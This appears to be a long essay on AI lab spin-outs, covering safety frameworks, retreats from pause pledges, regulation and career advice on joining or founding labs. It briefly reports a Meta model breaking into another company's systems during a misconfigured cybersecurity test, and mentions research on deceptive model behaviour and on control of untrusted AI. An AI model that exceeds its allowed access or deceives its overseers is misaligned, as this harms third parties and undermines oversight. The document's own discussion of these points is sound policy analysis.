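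The scores have several weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This may make the grades harsh for everyone and favour companies like Anthropic whose leaders talk openly about such risks. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence about them. Answering the survey was one of the 37 indicators.

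Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its models. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, since a company can publish one along with its model weights.

The Future of Life Institute warns that its index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on what the institute can document. A small lab with careful people and few documents would score poorly, and an outsider would struggle to tell it apart from a careless one.

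### Whether the parent lab becomes less careful

Critics of spin-outs argue that a lab gets worse when its most safety-minded people leave. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) gives this some indirect support. Using fifty years of data on Silicon Valley law firms, Phillips found that when someone left to found a new firm, the parent became more likely to fail and the new firm more likely to survive. The size of the effect depended on the founder's rank at the parent firm and on how long ago they had left.

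Phillips measured survival, however, and a lab can lose its most cautious people and still do very well commercially. OpenAI has grown enormously since Anthropic's founders left. It also ranks second in the index, so their departure did not leave it unusually bad by industry standards. But the index can't show how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed.

How much a departure weakens safety at the parent company depends largely on how much power the departing staff had. If executives can overrule the safety group, keeping a few more cautious employees might have changed little, which is roughly Amodei's case for leaving. If the people who leave are senior enough to block a launch, the parent loses more. A resignation may also help those who remain if it forces the company to answer their concerns, but there is little evidence on how often that happens.

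### How far rivals copied Anthropic

The main test of Anthropic's "race to the top" argument is whether rivals copied its safety practices. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws. The policy set capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each level. It also included a commitment to pause both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

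Other companies adopted similar policies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

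It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, before any company had one. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three. Later policies followed a public pledge at an international summit, with legislation on the way in Europe and California. Anthropic probably deserves a good deal of credit for showing that a company could adopt such a policy and keep operating, but some version of the norm might have spread without Anthropic.

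The copies also vary widely in quality. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving 0% if the framework didn't mention it. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. Cohere, another spin-out whose founders included a former Google researcher, came last with 8%. Its framework was mostly about harms like malware and illegal discrimination and explicitly set aside the risk of AI systems acting autonomously.

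A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The immaturity of the field doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since each of those practices was already in some company's framework. Governance had the largest gap, with a median score of 20% against a possible 75%. Most companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, a post that even a small lab could create.

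These scores measure what companies promised and don't show whether they kept those promises. Anthropic was scored on version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

### The retreat from pause commitments

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The company gave three main reasons. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its model weights against the most capable state hackers.

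Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies had made their commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind reasons that its safeguards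 will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Meta had promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it admitted the problem openly. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would pass, but it says it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also added new duties and now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself.

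Critics reply that a promise to pause is only needed when there is pressure to continue. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no lab's commitments are worth anything. The critics seem right about the pledge itself. Rivals were always likely to keep going, so a company that wasn't prepared to pause in that situation should not have made an unconditional promise.

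Parts of the frameworks still have value. California, New York and the EU now require some developers to have one, and both Anthropic and GovAI trace those laws partly to the early voluntary policies. Developers have kept publishing frameworks more consistently than they have kept the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have since endorsed slowing or pausing, but only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time.

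Anyone who relies on a new lab's pledge should therefore check whether it still applies when a rival ignores the same danger, and how easily the company can change it. METR's *Published company policies* records that Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026. The policy's current version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Evaluators that compete with no lab

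Former lab staff can also spread safety practice without building a frontier model or adding to competition between labs. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, founded METR, which helped start the practice of publishing safety frameworks and now tracks which companies have one.

METR also has access that other outsiders lack. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they did not control its conclusions. The report is much stronger evidence than a company's own account, though it exists only because these four companies, none of them a neolab, agreed to take part.

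Evaluators can make mistakes. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the test, giving the model unintended internet access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. An evaluator that depends on labs for income may also hesitate to criticize them. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial ties to the people who test their models, and the same question is worth asking of any spin-out that advertises independent testing.

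### Spin-outs that the rules miss

Laws can require some of these practices whatever the founders believe, but many such laws exempt young companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review, its strictest duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that framework.

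A California State Assembly committee proposed exempting companies with revenue below $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a later analysis for the Assembly, legislators then responded to opposition by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

A revenue threshold works badly for neolabs. Safe Superintelligence could use its new chips to train a model above the computing threshold and still not count as a large developer, because it has no revenue. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled the company. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but only when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. A lab that keeps its work private until it reaches superintelligence might never have to publish one.

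The EU's rules depend on the model rather than on the developer's revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were on the first list of signatories, in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Inflection, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines were not on the list, though the law would still apply to them if they offered such a model in Europe. Mistral has not published a framework, but it may have given one to regulators.

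The US government and the largest AI companies have agreed on a voluntary review of new models for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the terms. Nolan's sources say the review covers only closed models, so it appears to exclude the open-weight models that Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines release. Some people see this exemption as an advantage for companies trying to catch up, but smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models the government has approved.

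The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers even fewer companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and create a board committee to read the results. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Of the spin-outs in the table, only Anthropic signed. Nvidia's signature doesn't commit Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, which it helps fund.

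## Deciding whether to stay, join a spin-out, found one or work outside the labs

Most of the rules don't apply to young labs, so much of the checking falls to the people those labs try to hire. Someone with an offer has to work out what the company will build, what would happen if they turned the offer down, what their job would be, what holds the company to its safety promises, and what would make them leave. It helps to answer these questions in order, because an early answer can be enough to decide. If the company plans to design drugs or sell accounting software, it won't join the race, and a recruit can treat the offer like any other job offer.

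### What declining would change

People often excuse a job they have doubts about by saying that somebody else would take it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, finds this excuse weak in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It argues that a company makes an offer because it expects better work from this candidate than from the next one. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra person means extra work done. The excuse is probably even weaker for founders. The investors who put $1.1 billion into David Silver's company would probably not have given that much to someone else with the same plan.

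The effect of joining a spin-out also depends on what job the person would otherwise do. An engineer who moves there from OpenAI shifts effort from one competitor in the AI race to another. Someone who leaves an outside evaluator such as METR for the same job adds effort to the race and weakens scrutiny of it.

The choice also depends on the job itself. 80,000 Hours favours safety research, information security and work on release policies. It warns against most other posts, including sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the candidate trusts the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. Protecting a model from theft is probably useful whoever owns it, while the value of publicity work depends on the owner. Among technical jobs, training larger models speeds up progress more than building applications does. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies steering applicants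 for safety posts towards other work during hiring. In a company of thirty people, a safety researcher could easily end up helping with the next training run.

### Whether careful people should work at the frontier

80,000 Hours judges jobs at AI labs case by case. It last revised its advice substantially in August 2024, and its founder, Benjamin Todd, still called the question "complicated" in May 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. Todd thinks the labs are among the best places for technical safety research, partly because staff there can get their ideas into the product. But he finds it suspiciously convenient when people conclude that the most useful thing they can do is take a prestigious, highly paid job. He wants them to have a concrete plan that requires working inside a lab.

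A critic in the discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* says that this kind of advice gave the most ethically motivated people a "green light" to join companies, which left universities with fewer independent critics. 80,000 Hours also recommends universities, government institutes and nonprofits as alternatives, though that doesn't show how many readers chose them. Its advice has a disclosed conflict of interest, because Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

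The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) makes one of the more candid cases for joining Anthropic. He argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as developing good tests for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do them, and that this outweighs its contribution to the AI race. Even if he is wrong about that, he would consider joining if his own work there did more good than harm.

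Carlsmith also sees a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and says no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thinks the only viable reason to try to build it is that someone else might otherwise do so.

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), Joe Rogero says no to every engineer who asks about joining one. He argues that a lab's main product is faster AI progress, and that it will use safety research for the same purpose. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety technique and made chatbots marketable. Todd accepts that safety work sometimes speeds up AI progress, but he finds it more frightening to imagine AI advancing just as fast without that work.

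Rogero also doubts that a newcomer can steer a lab or raise the alarm. Senior staff see the important evidence first, a whistleblower gets one chance, and there may never be a moment that outsiders recognize as the danger point. The usual reply is that even a few people inside a reckless company could get the easiest and most neglected safeguards adopted. Todd takes this seriously but thinks few people can do it. He says those who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, as nearly everyone especially worried about safety did at OpenAI.

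Some critics want a halt to frontier development and think people can best push for it from outside the labs. Carlsmith supports a halt of the right kind, but answers that many versions would only allow more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. Todd traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who believes that alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) can't be made to work in time has little reason to join any lab. Recent statements from the industry lend some support to that belief. One man quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

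Carlsmith's argument applies less well to a new lab than to Anthropic. If one careful company at the frontier can already test for danger and publish what it finds, a second has to offer something more. It might offer independence, since Carlsmith worries that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the safety community's talent and could encourage groupthink. That helps only if the new lab's leaders deserve trust. Otherwise the lab is just "another player to an AI arms race", as a commenter on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* said of Anthropic.

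For safety research, a spin-out can be the worst place to work. Its models are usually weaker than the parent lab's, and it is less independent than a nonprofit. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped pioneer methods for using AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted, and worked with Anthropic to study deceptive behaviour in models. Researchers who study how models work internally can often use open-weight models, such as those of Thinking Machines, which anyone can download without working there. Staying at a large lab makes the most sense when the research needs its unreleased models, or when the person has enough authority to change a release.

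On balance, the critics' case seems stronger against founding another frontier lab than against working on safety at an existing one.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a venture has a 5% chance of becoming the fourth lab in the race, and that a fourth lab adds six percentage points of catastrophe risk, as in Gan's main version. Founding the venture then adds 5% of six points, or 0.3 points. A recruit who raises its chance from 5% to 5.5% adds another 0.03 points.

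To offset these harms, the founder needs at least a three-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and the recruit needs a three-in-10,000 chance. These thresholds may be hard to meet. If 1,000 safety researchers together reduced the risk by ten percentage points, each would contribute 0.01 points on average, a third of what the recruit needs. A recruit five times as effective as the average would contribute 0.05 points and exceed the threshold. So would a founder who employed 50 average safety researchers, for a total of 0.5 points, but only if those researchers would otherwise have done no safety work. If they would have done equally good work at a nonprofit, employing them adds no benefit.

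A founder could also offset the risk a new lab adds by changing what other labs do. Gan calculates that if three racing labs each used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though they would respond by racing harder. A 1.4% chance of causing that change would be enough to offset the added risk. But if the company has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier and can influence other labs only once it gets there, it would then need about a 28% chance of persuading them all. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy, but they have not copied anything as demanding as this shift in computing power.

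The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Cost of founding, in points | Cost of joining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Even odds that someone equally good would do it instead | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| The new lab brings its own danger and no lab slows down | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Only two labs are racing already | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Four labs are racing already | 0 | 0 |
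| The venture has a 50% chance, which the recruit raises to 55% | 3 | 0.3 |

If the benefit is 0.5 points for the founder and 0.05 for the recruit, going ahead is the better choice in all of the first three rows. This changes if only two labs are racing or if the venture is likely to reach the frontier. Replaceability matters less here than it usually does in career advice, unless a replacement is nearly certain. The zero for a fifth lab is only slightly reassuring, because it disappears in the version of the model where each lab adds its own danger.

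The 5% also needs checking against the particular company. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives SSI a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027 and a 50% chance by April 2031. For Ineffable, the corresponding dates are August 2029 and October 2036. So 5% looks reasonable for Ineffable if the race is over by 2028, but far too low for SSI if it lasts until 2031. FutureSearch counts any lab with one of the five best models. Gan's model uses the chance of becoming an equal competitor, which is harder, so the forecasts are probably too high for that purpose. They still suggest that a recruit should first ask how long the race will last.

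None of this accounts for the risk that the founders are more reckless than anyone already racing. In Polborn's model, that risk could outweigh everything in the table, and a recruit can judge it only by questioning the founders.

### Questions for the founders

A recruit can begin by asking who can stop a release, and who can overrule or dismiss that person. At a company like SSI, which may not release anything for years, it is more useful to ask who can stop a training run. Founders who have run a lab before should be able to describe a time when they delayed something for safety reasons and what they lost by doing so. Todd recommends judging leaders by specific decisions like these, and by whether they kept their commitments, rather than by "vibes", as most people do.

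The resources a lab gives its safety team are harder to fake than its statements about safety. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received that computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to 80,000 Hours. A recruit to a safety team should ask how many chips the team has this month and who can take them away.

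The founders should also say which investors have board seats, which decisions those investors can veto, and whether they can force a sale. Suppliers can have just as much power. FutureSearch reports that Reflection AI rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A lab in that position can't easily afford a long pause, even if its safety framework requires one.

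Public benefit status gives limited protection. It requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American startups register, only shareholders, not employees or the public, can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them.

A trust can be stronger if it chooses directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Founders who advertise a trust should be able to say how large a majority could do this and who holds the shares.

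A board with clear legal power over an AI company can still have little control in practice, because the company's main asset is its researchers, and they can leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned after employees threatened to quit and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Most of the board lost their seats.

Founders often have no prepared answer for what happens to their safety promises if a larger company takes over. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggests that the giants could eventually buy promising startups that run short of resources. The buyer may inherit the startup's contracts in a full purchase, but they stay with the old company in a reverse acqui-hire, where the buyer hires staff and licenses technology without buying the company. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal*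 (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive. After a deal like that, any safety policy the startup had would still apply to the old company, but its leaders would be gone, and the people and technology would come under the buyer's rules.

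A recruit can ask whether the board or trust must approve a licensing deal as well as a sale, whether safety conditions would still apply to the technology after a deal, and what ordinary employees' shares would then be worth.

### Terms that limit leaving and speaking

A researcher's freedom to start or join a rival depends heavily on where they work. California law voids almost all employee non-compete clauses, including those signed in other states. The main exception is for owners who sell a business, which can include founders. Otherwise, someone who leaves OpenAI in San Francisco can found a competitor immediately, although confidentiality and trade-secret rules still apply.

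DeepMind's contracts can keep some London staff from joining rivals for months, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, describes some employees spending six months on "garden leave" after they resign, paid but not working, and a smaller number spending a year. Google defends its terms as standard. A founder who waits a year can miss a whole generation of models, though someone worried about racing might welcome the delay.

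Britain has promised to change its rules on non-compete clauses but had not done so by the end of October 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation on October 9, saying that some companies had gone "too far", as James (2026) reported in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) calls the plan a ban, but Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes it as a restriction on their use. The Budget later that month gave employers little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Even a ban might not free DeepMind's researchers. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to rely more on garden leave instead. For now, anyone leaving should assume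 that their clause still applies and ask a lawyer how much of it a court would enforce.

Restrictions on speaking can last longer than restrictions on work. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or disclosing that the agreements existed. It dropped the practice after a public outcry and released former staff from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. 80,000 Hours warns that a lab could still find other ways to apply pressure. Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic, which is itself a spin-out.

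Carlsmith settled the terms for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if this arrangement failed. Recruits who want similar terms have the most leverage before they sign.

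Unvested equity is shares that an employee will own only after staying long enough, usually several years. Someone who quits on principle may therefore lose a lot of money, and 80,000 Hours says these "golden handcuffs" keep some people in jobs after they think they should leave. Owning shares in a lab can also put off later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators.

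A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people who assess a model's safety should not stand to lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hardly affected his decisions. Another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, which seems the better argument. Carlsmith accepted his shares and the conflict of interest for now, partly so that he could donate some of the money, and is trying to make sure he can comfortably afford to lose the shares.

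Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its employees can work out how much money they would give up by leaving. Staff at a neolab hold shares that are harder to sell and may become worthless, so they can't count on those shares to support them if they resign.

### How the choice goes wrong

Todd says that people grow more like their colleagues and that their standards can slide gradually, so he suggests writing down in advance what would make them act and giving the list to friends who will hold them to it. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, takes as a model the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the atomic bomb project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb, and resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not. Someone who joins a spin-out because a worse company would otherwise win should write down what would show that this was no longer true.

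Conditions for leaving a lab are of little use if they are so dramatic that most employees would never be sure they had been met. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice, and that in less certain cases it would depend on what a pause could achieve. That may be a sensible test for someone running a company, but most employees could more easily tell when the company had broken an ordinary promise.

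One early warning sign is that a company puts off safety work until after the product. The founders may say that they need a model before they can test one, which is partly true. But they can still hire a head of safety, reserve computing power and decide who may stop a release. If the company reschedules these steps every time it reschedules the launch, it is putting the product ahead of safety.

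A company may promise a safety framework without saying when it will publish it, and Mistral and Inflection show how long such a promise can go unmet. A recruit can ask for a publication date before signing and treat a missed date as a reason to leave.

Funding rounds deserve particular attention because new investors can ask for changes to a company's mission or structure that its founders would not have proposed. In 2024, OpenAI began trying to end its nonprofit's direct control, which would let it pursue shareholder value with fewer constraints. A younger company may change only a few words of its mission, for example by replacing a promise never to release a product early with a promise to release products responsibly. Employees can spot such changes by keeping a copy of the mission they joined under and comparing it with the new one after each round.

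The recruit's job can also shift from testing models to improving them. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice such changes, and to keep friends outside the company and some savings so that they are able to leave. Someone whose contract allows a long non-compete may need those savings to last a year.
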